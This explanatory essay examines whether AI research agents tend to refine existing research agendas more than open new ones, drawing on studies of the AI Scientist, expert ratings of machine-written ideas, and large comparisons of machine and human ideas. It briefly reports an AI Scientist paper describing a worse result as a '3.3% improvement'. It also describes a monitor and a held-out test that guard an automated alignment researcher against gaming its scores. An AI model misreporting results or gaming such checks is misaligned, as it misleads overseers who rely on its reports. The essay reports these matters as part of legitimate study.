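# Whether AI research assistants will favor refining research agendas over opening new ones

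## What it means to refine a research agenda or to open one

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of scientific research by itself, such as reading earlier papers, proposing an idea, coding and running a test of it, and writing up the result. Research agents have written complete machine learning papers since 2024, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used them for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Most research addresses questions that somebody has already posed. Research also needs new questions, and it is unclear whether research agents will pose them as readily as they do the rest of the work.

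A research agenda consists of a problem, the terms in which researchers state it, and the ways of making progress on it that they accept. Refining an agenda means making progress on the problem as it stands, with better methods, measurements or proofs. Opening one means posing a problem, or a way of stating one, that others can then work on, so an original question does not open an agenda if nobody can work on it.

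### Two papers about mazes

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) opened an agenda with *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training a neural network is a search in which a learning algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until the network scores well on an objective that programmers wrote. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the finished network might run its own search, as a planning program does, with an objective that nobody wrote. They called such a network a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below", and asked when training will produce one and what its objective will be. They gave the name "inner alignment problem" to the task of getting the inner objective to match the written one. The "outer" problem is to write an objective that matches what the programmers want.

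The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things, and training doesn't distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. The paper gave other researchers a vocabulary, a set of arguments and an overview of topics to study.

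By 2025 there was a literature on a closely related problem called goal misgeneralization. An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it stays competent in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy, a goal that mostly called for the same behavior in training. This definition depends only on behavior, whereas the 2019 definitions concern a search inside the network. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce goal misgeneralization in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their maze, a simulated mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is the proxy for "go to the cheese".

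Their argument turns on what the training method optimizes. The standard choice is average reward over the training mazes. Suppose the cheese lies away from the corner in a fraction α of those mazes, and total reward per maze runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average. Real training only gets within some margin ε of the best possible average, so if α ≤ ε, the corner-seeking mouse passes as good enough. The alternative is to optimize regret, the gap between what a policy π earns in a maze θ and what the best policy would earn there:

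G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is expected reward. An adversary picks the mix of mazes where the mouse's regret is highest, and the mouse is trained to minimize that regret. The mouse can no longer succeed by ignoring the cheese, because the adversary moves it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the optimum on this objective is also within ε of the best achievable reward under any mix of the available mazes. In experiments, the standard method produced mice that went to the corner. The regret-based methods were better at preventing this, but not perfect. All of this assumes that the reward signal stays correct in the unusual mazes, which may not be true of a real system.

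Work on the 2025 paper began with a known test of success, whether the mouse goes to the cheese, while Hubinger and colleagues had no such test.

Some refining is narrower still, changing one part of an existing tool while keeping the same problem and measure of success. A sparse autoencoder, a standard tool for interpreting neural networks, re-expresses a network's internal activity using only a few active features at a time. Researchers judge it by how accurately it reconstructs the original activity at a given level of sparsity. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin and Townsend, 2026) replaces one fixed component with a trainable one, adding 20 parameters, and improves reconstruction at the same sparsity across three language models.

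### Older versions of the distinction

Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* has the best-known version of the distinction between refining a research agenda and opening one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a scientist doing "normal science" is like someone solving a crossword. The puzzle is of a familiar type, it probably has a solution, and finding it depends mainly on the solver's ability. A paradigm makes this possible. It is an admired piece of past work that suggests further puzzles and ways to attack them, and supplies the standard for judging answers. Revolutions replace the paradigm, usually after troublesome anomalies have accumulated. Kuhn did not look down on normal science. He thought it progresses only because scientists commit to shared assumptions, and he wrote of an "essential tension" between that conservatism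 and the wish to innovate.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described a similar tension in organizations between exploitation (refinement, efficiency and execution) and exploration (search, risk-taking and play). An organization needs both, but exploitation brings quick, clear feedback, while the benefits of exploration come later and are less certain. Anything that learns from feedback will therefore get better at exploitation faster, and each improvement makes exploration look less attractive. March also simulated 50 people who learn from a shared organizational code, which is updated to reflect the beliefs of the best-informed among them. When individuals adopted the code more slowly, the group ended up knowing more, because their differing beliefs lasted long enough to influence the code.

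*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013), a preprint of a paper published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015, measures how often human scientists explore. It uses about 6.5 million abstracts from a biomedical database and links two chemicals whenever an article deals with both. In work published from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated known ones, 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network. Articles with only known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical.

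Novelty therefore brings modestly more citations. For someone who cares only about citations, a new-link project is at least as good a bet as a safe one if it is at least 76% as likely to succeed, and Foster and colleagues doubted that the odds are that good. Their data leave out projects that failed before publication, so scientists probably attempt more novel work than the counts suggest. Linking two chemicals for the first time is also a much smaller step than opening a new agenda. Even so, the data give a rough human baseline. Scientists refine most of the time, so a research agent that did the same would not differ from them for that reason alone.

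Opening and refining are two ends of a scale, and none of these pairs divides cleanly between them. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected to Kuhn that revisions of basic ideas are common in ordinary science and less dramatic than Kuhn supposed. The discovery of DNA's structure needed no Kuhnian crisis but still opened up a great deal of biology. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an analysis of almost 18 million papers in which the most cited work combined conventional knowledge with one unusual pairing of earlier research. The maze papers are mixed too. Hubinger and colleagues were partly restating a worry that earlier writers had discussed under the name "optimization daemons", while Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to write a new formal definition of the situation they were studying, which others can now use.

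Refining an agenda can be as hard and as important as opening one. Foster and colleagues mention Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a risky strategy that can leave a scientist looking unproductive for years. Yet Wiles was working on a problem more than three centuries old, so his proof was refining, of the most difficult kind. In alignment, a reliable fix for a known failure would be worth more than most new ways of describing failures.

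### How a research agent works

The simplest agents work by hill-climbing, which means they change the method, measure the result, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. In March, Fortune (2026) described "autoresearch", a system in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

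Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built a fuller version at Anthropic. People begin by choosing a failure to fix, such as deception, and the public tests that will measure it. Four agents then search the literature and write a shared survey. After that, five research agents work in parallel, each going through the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey, a briefing on the problem and a leaderboard of everything tried so far, searches the web again, and ranks a few candidate methods.
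2. It writes up its first choice as a short paper, before any results exist.
3. A separate AI monitor reads the code and rejects it if it breaks the rules, for instance by training on test data.
4. The agent trains a small model with the method for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and checks that it has not lost general ability.
6. The score and the code go up on the shared leaderboard, and the agent starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

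The cycle runs for up to 48 hours or until scores stop rising. The researchers reserve a test that the agents cannot optimize against, to check whether the winning method works beyond the tests used to develop it.

Inside this loop, the agents can choose any training method and, within the rules, any data. They cannot decide that deception is the wrong thing to fix, or that the tests measure something else. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, distinguishes setting the research area, forming the specific question, and choosing which results to show. In earlier demonstrations, people set the area and chose the results, and the systems generated their own ideas and hypotheses within those bounds. Fujimura's agent forms its own question within an area set by a sentence or two of instructions, and Fujimura reports every evaluation run. An agent can therefore pose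 questions when its instructions call for it, but whether any of those questions opens an agenda depends on what other researchers can do with it.

### The 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher

People proposed handing alignment research to machines before there were agents able to do it. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team that would try to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, using 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at great scale.

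Three weeks later, in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike sorted the work of such a system into two "buckets". The first was ordinary machine learning work: implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second was choosing what to work on, from broad research directions down to the next experiment. Leike expected the AI industry to automate the first bucket whatever his team did. He saw the second as the team's real job because alignment was "still so vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about which direction to take.

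Leike had said that the system could be useful while doing only small, well-scoped tasks, such as suggesting next steps for a finished paper. Filan objected that choosing a good next step seems to require understanding the big picture. Leike replied that people could put the broader goals into the prompt and then judge whether each suggestion looked like a better direction than any they could have thought of. That approach depends on people being able to recognize a good direction when the system suggests one.

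OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and folded its work into other research groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The project continued elsewhere. Leike co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an Anthropic study of April 2026, and Chen and colleagues cite the 2023 plan as a forerunner. Both Anthropic studies gave agents a problem that people had already stated and a way to score the answer.

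### Three questions and four possible causes

Whether research agents will favor refining breaks down into three questions, and evidence on one of them can easily pass for evidence on another.

Whether AI research assistants will favor refining agendas over opening new ones depends on three questions. The first is whether they can open agendas at all. A single good example would be strong evidence that they can, even if most attempts failed. The second is whether they tend to open agendas when they are free to choose, which can be tested by comparing many of their proposals with people's. Using that kind of evidence, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) describes current agents as better suited to "local elaboration than exploration", even when they were asked for novel ideas. The third is whether people will ask them to open agendas. An agent could be capable of posing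 new problems and still work only on benchmarks because its owners want that. Wen and colleagues hope that giving agents this kind of work will free people for vaguer and riskier work.

If AI research assistants do favor refining agendas, the most obvious explanation is limited ability. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, concludes that they can find and implement practical approaches but that "genuine innovation remains rare". In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and interesting, but when early experiments gave weak results, the agents tended to add qualifications or fall back on less ambitious hypotheses. If ability is the limit, better models should help much more than better instructions.

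A second possible explanation is habit. A model might be able to propose something further afield and still default to the familiar, because its training rewarded answers that a person or a program could check quickly. March's argument about feedback predicts this, though it concerned organizations and is not a measurement of language models. In one of Fujimura's development runs, 7 of 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own computing resources. Seven candidates also repeated ones from the previous run, which the agent could not see. Fujimura then removed the restriction to computer science, suggested societal problems, and told the agent not to draw topics from its resource limits. After these changes, 14 of 15 candidates concerned societal problems, and none repeated the earlier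 ones. Several instructions changed at once, so this was not a controlled experiment, but a default that moves so far after a few sentences of instruction does not look like a hard limit on what the model can propose. The change in topics does not show that the new questions were deeper.

The tilt toward refining could also come from the tasks. Wen and colleagues call a task outcome-gradable when an automatic score can measure success at it. Such tasks suit research agents because an agent can try hundreds of ideas without waiting for a person to read them. But the score fixes the problem in advance. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that automated research systems propose and rank hypotheses "only within a given objective and by fixed criteria". In the loop that Chen and colleagues built, an agent would gain nothing by proposing a better definition of deception.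 If this explanation is right, the tilt should shrink when there is no score and the agent has to decide for itself what counts as progress.

The last possibility is that new framings are hard to judge, for people as well as machines. If a paradigm supplies the standard for judging solutions, as Kuhn thought, then there is no agreed standard for judging a proposal to change the problem. Agents might produce good new framings that reviewers, human or automatic, pass over in favor of work they know how to grade. Developers would also struggle to train models to produce better framings, because training needs some signal of which framings are better. In June 2019, no benchmark could have scored the question of what objective a mesa-optimizer will have, so other researchers had to read the argument and decide whether to spend their time on it.

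## The AI Scientist and the first tests of machine-written ideas

The AI Scientist was the first research agent to produce complete machine learning papers. The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI built it with university researchers in Britain and Canada, and Lu, Lu and colleagues presented it in *The AI Scientist* (August 2024) as a system for "open-ended" discovery. But the first version could not propose anything until a person supplied a working experiment.

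### A template that fixed the question

That starting experiment was a code template, a small program that trains a simple model and measures how well it does. Lu and colleagues used three templates, the first of which trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to arrange points on a plane into given shapes, including a dinosaur. The second trains a small language model on Shakespeare and other text. The third is for studying grokking, a poorly understood effect in which a network suddenly starts getting unseen problems right, long after it has mastered its training examples.

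Each run began with a template and one or two seed ideas, such as changing the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training). A language model used these to propose another idea, with an experimental plan and its own ratings for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It did this about 50 times, each time with its earlier ideas as input. It then searched a database of papers and dropped ideas that looked too similar to existing work. For each remaining idea, a coding assistant edited the template and ran up to five rounds of experiments, with up to four attempts to fix code that crashed. The system wrote up the results as a conference paper, and an automated reviewer scored the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper cost about $10 to $15.

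The system's template settled the data, the model to beat and the initial measure of success. Lu and colleagues describe the system as "free to explore any possible research direction" from there, but the obvious proposal was a change to the model that would improve the measure. Most of the ten papers they highlight propose such a change. The one they examined most closely proposes splitting the diffusion model into a branch for overall shape and a branch for local detail. Error fell by 12.8% on the dinosaur shape but rose by 3.3% on another, and the paper reported the rise as a "3.3% improvement". Lu and colleagues thought the method did help, though probably not for the reason the paper gave, and compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea without fully understanding why it works.

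The grokking template was looser, because a researcher can ask when and why the effect happens as well as how to speed it up. One of the resulting papers examined whether networks start to generalize when they become more compressible. Lu and colleagues found the idea particularly interesting but the execution poor, because the system measured compressibility only by counting the parameters above a threshold. A human team later published a better-executed study of a very similar idea. This is only one case, and grokking was already a known puzzle, but the example fits the suggestion that the tendency toward refining comes partly from the task.

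The novelty check was weak. Each model judged its own ideas, and 49 of the 51 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced for the diffusion template passed. Lu and colleagues also noticed very similar ideas across different runs and even different models.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They had assumed that a prompt would be enough to start it, but had to write a template themselves. Their template used a simple recommendation algorithm, with the goal of reducing its energy use. Eight of the ten ideas the system generated mention either matrix factorization, the technique behind that algorithm, or stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method that one of their seed ideas had already mentioned. One of the other two, "Green metrics for sustainable recommender systems", was at least about what to measure.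 The system labeled micro-batching, a well-established technique, as novel.

The experiments were no better. Five of 12 failed because of coding errors, and one that was supposed to save energy improved accuracy but used more computing. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but found it remarkable that a full paper needed only about 3.5 hours of human time.

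### The second version and its workshop trial

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *The AI Scientist-v2* that the first version had mostly proposed incremental changes to existing code. They removed the code templates. The new system first writes something like the abstract of a grant proposal, searching the literature as it goes, and then writes its own code.

They also replaced the single line of experiments with a tree search. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots. The system marks a node as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds a problem with the plots. It then extends several nodes at once, either debugging broken ones or improving promising ones. The search has four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or vary parts of a method to see which of them matter.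 At the end of each stage, a language model chooses the best node as the starting point for the next. The tree search lets the system test an idea in many more ways, but it does not widen the choice of ideas, because it starts only after the system has one.

Yamada and colleagues tested the system on a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with the organizers' permission. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collected negative and unexpected results in deep learning. People made several of the choices that led to the submissions:

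- They took the topic from the workshop's website and gave it to the system, which produced about 20 ideas.
- They changed the instructions to ask for real-world applications, in fields such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more.
- They picked three ideas, ran each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each.

During each run, the system worked alone, and nobody edited its code or text. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. They gave one of the three manuscripts scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which passed the acceptance threshold and placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed in advance.

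The paper was about compositional generalization, a network's ability to handle new combinations of parts it already knows, which researchers had studied for years. The system proposed penalizing a network during training whenever its internal representation changed sharply from one step of the input to the next. In tests on made-up arithmetic expressions, the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes did harm. Reviewers liked the clear negative result but asked why anyone would have expected the penalty to help. Yamada and colleagues later found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes even the negative result doubtful. At best, the paper showed that one new fix for a known problem does not work, which is a legitimate contribution to a workshop on disappointing results but refines an existing research agenda rather than opening a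 new one.

One acceptance is also weak evidence of ability. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that developers can submit many cheap papers and report only the successes, and that a second committee would reject about half of the papers NeurIPS accepts. Yamada and colleagues did report all three submissions, and they said they were testing whether the system could get at least one paper accepted, not how often it would.

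*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* that March, covers both versions. The workshop had accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three manuscripts was good enough for the main conference.

The *Nature* paper's new evidence came from an updated automated reviewer. On papers from 2025, which postdate its training data, the reviewer matched the conference's decisions with 66% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers had scored the same in a NeurIPS experiment on a different set of papers. The automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer language models and from systems that could run more experiments. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that later versions will be much more capable. They may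 well be, but the reviewer was trained only on overall quality, so its scores would also rise if the systems were only getting better at refining existing ideas. Lu and colleagues write that it is unclear how far AI systems can produce ideas resembling "great conceptual leaps in science".

### Experts rate the ideas

A finished paper is an awkward way to judge an idea, because bad code can make a good idea look bad. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas before anyone had tried them. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each, and 79 to review ideas without knowing where they came from. Some did both, so there were 104 participants in all.

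The machine ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, the agent retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by repeatedly comparing them in pairs. Human and machine proposals followed the same form, and a language model rewrote them all in the same style so that the prose would not reveal their origin.

Across 298 reviews, the machine ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The ideas Si picked by hand as the agent's best averaged 5.81. The machine ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that gap was not statistically significant.

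The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and compared which ideas each half put at the top and bottom, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the agent generated were distinct.

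Nobody in this study was free to choose a problem, which matters more for the question of opening agendas. All the ideas were about prompting, or improving a language model's results by changing its instructions, and each had to fit one of seven topics, such as bias, factual accuracy or mathematics. People picked a topic from the list, and the agent was given the same one. Si and colleagues set these limits because otherwise they might have measured which topics people and models tend to choose. The limits made the comparison fairer, but they also meant that a high novelty score usually reflected an unfamiliar method for a familiar problem.

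### Experts carry the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a machine-written idea (24 projects) or a human-written one (19). Participants could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method, and did not know whether a person or a machine had written their idea. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

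| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | Machine ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The machine ideas' final averages were also lower, but with only 43 projects, the differences were not statistically significant. The study shows that the machine ideas lost their early lead, but it does not establish whether the human ideas were better.

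Expected effectiveness unsurprisingly fell once there were real results, but the drop in novelty is odder because the core methods had not changed. Stricter reviewers would presumably have marked down the human ideas too, but the human ideas' novelty score hardly moved. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that were hard to see in the proposals. Some of the machine ideas' apparent novelty seems to have come from how they read as proposals. Scores before and after the projects were carried out were only weakly related in most cases, and the machine ideas that had sounded more exciting tended to be less exciting once somebody had tried them.

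A novelty rating based on a proposal alone is weak evidence that an idea is worth pursuing, and even weaker evidence that it would open an agenda. Carrying out the idea is a better test, but it suits ideas that someone can finish in three months, and Si and colleagues had chosen ideas of that size. The test would not have suited the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, which offered no method to run.

### What later systems changed

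These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and the systems built since then can do far more of the work. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys developments through June 2026. One system, FARS, ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers. Another, ARIS, ran more than 20 experiments overnight, dropped claims that its results did not support, and revised its draft until the review score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. A third, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of a leading language conference in 2025, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers. But Kong and colleagues concluded that fully autonomous systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences, and that generated ideas still often got worse when somebody implemented them.

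Many newer systems have less freedom to choose their own questions. AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms by generating programs and scoring them automatically. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets coding agents rewrite their own code and keeps versions based on their scores on programming benchmarks. Both have more freedom over the method than the first AI Scientist had, but less over the goal than the second version had.

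Evaluators have also moved beyond rating one proposal at a time. Some now ask researchers with unpublished papers to grade an agent's attempt at the same question. A comparison of 219,655 machine-generated ideas reuses the AI Scientist's idea generator. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole distribution of machine ideas with the ideas in published human papers. Such a comparison can reveal a tilt toward certain types of research even when each idea looks novel to its reviewer.

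## A study of 219,655 machine-generated research ideas

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared sets of machine-generated ideas with human papers. The first version, in May 2026, covered 37,802 ideas about machine learning. A revision in July covered 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, including physics, medicine and sociology. The ideas were more similar to one another than human papers in the same research areas were, and few contained a research question that was not already in the papers the agents had started with.

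### Five papers in, one idea out

Tang and Yang grouped papers into research areas by their shared references, since papers on the same problem tend to cite the same earlier work. They drew 11,520 sets of five papers from 155 of these areas, with each set coming from a single area. Each set served as seed literature, the starting point given to an AI agent for its ideas. The agent saw only the papers' titles and abstracts and had to produce one idea.

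The study ran five agent frameworks on these sets. The simplest asks a language model for an idea. Another is the AI Scientist's idea generator, without the experiments. ResearchAgent chooses a problem, then a method, then an experiment, and a model scores its work at each stage. Agent Laboratory simulates a conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student. Co-Scientist, which Tang and Yang rebuilt from its published description, generates rival hypotheses, ranks them and writes a synthesis.

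Tang and Yang ran each framework with four open models of 8 to 35 billion parameters. They could afford only 2,400 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, out of 232,800 runs in total, and all 2,400 used seed papers from 2022.

Every framework's prompts called for novelty. Agent Laboratory's specified an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". But the prompts also directed the agents to stay close to the papers they had read. The simplest framework's prompt called for an idea "grounded in the literature above", and ResearchAgent's included an instruction to keep one target paper as "the focal point".

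One set of seed papers was about learning from graphs (data made of nodes and links) when the relevant nodes are far apart. It included a method based on random walks through the graph and another called Polynormer. From this set, the same language model produced "PolyWalker", "PolyWalk-LR" and "PolyDiff-GNN" in three of the frameworks. In the others, it produced two more methods, both of which use random walks. All five were new ways to solve the seed papers' problem.

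Given seed papers on video understanding and tool use, The AI Scientist's generator proposed a less predictable idea, a benchmark of altered videos to test whether models understand what causes an event or only predict what usually comes next. Other researchers could work on this, although the seed papers were already about causal reasoning and benchmarks.

### Measuring how far ideas spread

Two of the study's four measures use cosine distance. A language model first turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow. Texts on similar subjects have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows.

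Suppose each list had only two numbers, and three papers had the lists (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Each of these arrows has length 5. To get the cosine for the first two papers, multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the product of the lengths:

(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

The distance between these papers is 0.04. For the first and third papers, the cosine is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 25 = 0.6, so the distance is 0.40 and they are much less alike.

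Tang and Yang define exploration breadth as the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same research area. It was 0.554 for the machine ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the machine ideas were about 8% less spread out, a consistent but modest difference.

The second measure is the distance from an idea to the average of its five seed papers. Machine ideas were 0.322 away, while later human papers that cited at least one of the seeds were 0.410 away. This gap is bigger, but the comparison tends to place human papers farther away, because a paper can cite one seed in passing and be about something else, whereas the agent had read only those five abstracts when it started. In the May version, which used only human papers that cited at least two of the seeds, machine ideas were still closer.

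Embedding distance may not capture what people mean by a narrow idea. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had six models write research questions from background papers and compared them with questions that human authors had pursued from the same background. With the embedding model that Tang and Yang used, the human questions were slightly closer to the background papers than the machine questions. Yet experts who read a sample described many of the machine questions as narrow and too tied to those papers. A language model had reconstructed the human questions from the published papers, which may have pulled their wording toward the background. Still, distance can mislead because researchers can ask a bold question in familiar terms or describe a small tweak in new vocabulary.

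For the third measure, Tang and Yang listed the most common 10% of keywords in each field's papers from the following year. The machine ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, compared with 36.5% for the later human papers. A larger collection tends to cover more keywords even if its ideas are no more varied, and the measure does not correct for this. GPT-5.4, which had about a hundredth of the runs, covered only 7.3%.

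The last measure estimates scientific impact. An idea that exists only as a proposal has no citations, so Tang and Yang found the 20 most similar earlier human papers in the same area and averaged how far their log citations exceeded the norm for their area and year. The machine ideas scored 0.387 and the human papers 0.492, which corresponds to roughly 10% fewer citations if the logarithms are natural.

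This estimate is weak evidence. When Tang and Yang tested it on 16,500 human papers, its correlation with the papers' actual citation scores was only about 0.155. They also describe the human figure inconsistently, in one place as the same estimate from neighboring papers and in another as the human papers' own citations. The overall machine score of 0.387 is lower than the average for any of the five frameworks (0.411 to 0.427), which is impossible if the overall score and the framework averages cover the same ideas. And an idea that opened a new agenda might have no close neighbors, so the citations of the 20 nearest papers would be a poor guide to its prospects.

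### New methods for old questions

The agent typically took a problem from the papers it read and proposed another way to solve it. A language model separated each idea's research question from its technical methods and checked whether each already appeared in the five seed papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question absent from the seed papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. Of the study's findings, this one is the closest to the difference between refining a research agenda and opening a new one.

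The May version had a similar result from a different procedure, which counted a question as old if its embedding was close enough to one from the seed papers. By that standard, 14.9% of ideas had a new question. The rate was highest for the AI Scientist's generator (21.0%) and lowest for ResearchAgent (11.6%). The AI Scientist's prompt invites ideas that "challenge existing assumptions", while ResearchAgent's keeps a target paper as the focal point. The gap is consistent with the instructions causing part of the tilt toward refining, though the frameworks differ in other ways too.

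These labels are a rough guide to whether an idea would open an agenda. A question absent from five abstracts may be common elsewhere in the literature, so many of the 10.5% were probably not new to science. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) describes an earlier measure, also based on questions and methods, that accounts for the terms' "academic age". The labels could also miss a reframing, because the questions extracted in the May version included short phrases such as "semi-supervised decision tree learning", which could easily stay the same when the problem was stated in a new way. The bar for a new method was low, since "adaptive label smoothing" counted as new compared with "label smoothing".

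Tang and Yang had three language models label the ideas independently, with no human check of the labels. All three models agreed on 74.0% of the question labels, but models that nearly always answer "no new question" will often agree by chance. The published agreement statistics imply that the models found a new question in about 14% of ideas on average, that all three agreed on a new question in at most 6%, and that at least one model found one in 26% or more. The average rate is low, but which ideas count as having a new question depends heavily on which model labels them.

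The more serious problem is that the paper gives no comparable rate for human researchers. Human scientists mostly refine as well, so 10.5% could be low, normal or high for people starting from five related papers. Tang and Yang could have labeled the later human papers the same way, though they would have had to exclude any that cited a seed paper only in passing.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial substitute by comparing papers that human researchers published in 2026 with one another, in four areas of computer science. Depending on the area, 19% to 28% of the papers shared a problem with one of their closest neighbors, but 4% to 7% shared an approach. An approach is more specific than a problem, so two approaches are less likely to match. Some of the contrast between 10.5% and 90.4% would therefore probably appear in human work too.

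Comparing humans and models is more informative when both start from the same reading. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Ziyu Chen, Yilun Zhao and Arman Cohan took 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to each one. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. They then used a language model to sort the human and machine ideas into types. Two of the researchers had checked its labels on a sample.

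The need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas, but between 47.1% and 64.2% of the machine ideas, depending on the model. Models showed the same preference when the instructions were reworded, although the original wording invited connections by asking them to look for gaps across the papers. Ideas from different models were also closer to each other than to the human idea based on the same papers, so using several models may add less variety than one would hope.

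These results are good evidence that the machine ideas were less varied, but they do not show that the human ideas were more likely to open new agendas. For example, 9.1% of human ideas replaced one component of an existing method, compared with 0.9% of ideas from the two models examined. Replacing a component is a kind of refinement, and is often narrower than connecting two fields. The models' ideas clustered around one kind and people's around several, but many of those several kinds were also refinements.

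### Mathematics, sociology and business

The gaps varied considerably between fields. This table shows the machine figure minus the human figure for six of the 12 fields in Tang and Yang's study, so a negative number means the machine ideas scored lower.

| Field | Breadth | Distance from seeds | Coverage of next year's topics | Estimated impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −0.032 | −0.069 | −6.8 points | −0.161 |
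| Business | −0.041 | −0.059 | −8.4 points | −0.143 |
| Sociology | −0.045 | −0.037 | −11.9 points | −0.109 |
| Medicine | −0.025 | −0.040 | −14.1 points | −0.050 |
| Biology | −0.028 | −0.088 | −5.2 points | −0.028 |
| Mathematics | +0.008 | −0.045 | −10.1 points | −0.006 |

Mathematics was the only field in which machine ideas roughly matched human papers in both spread and estimated impact, with no statistically significant difference in either. Even there, the machine ideas were closer to their seed papers and covered fewer of the following year's topics.

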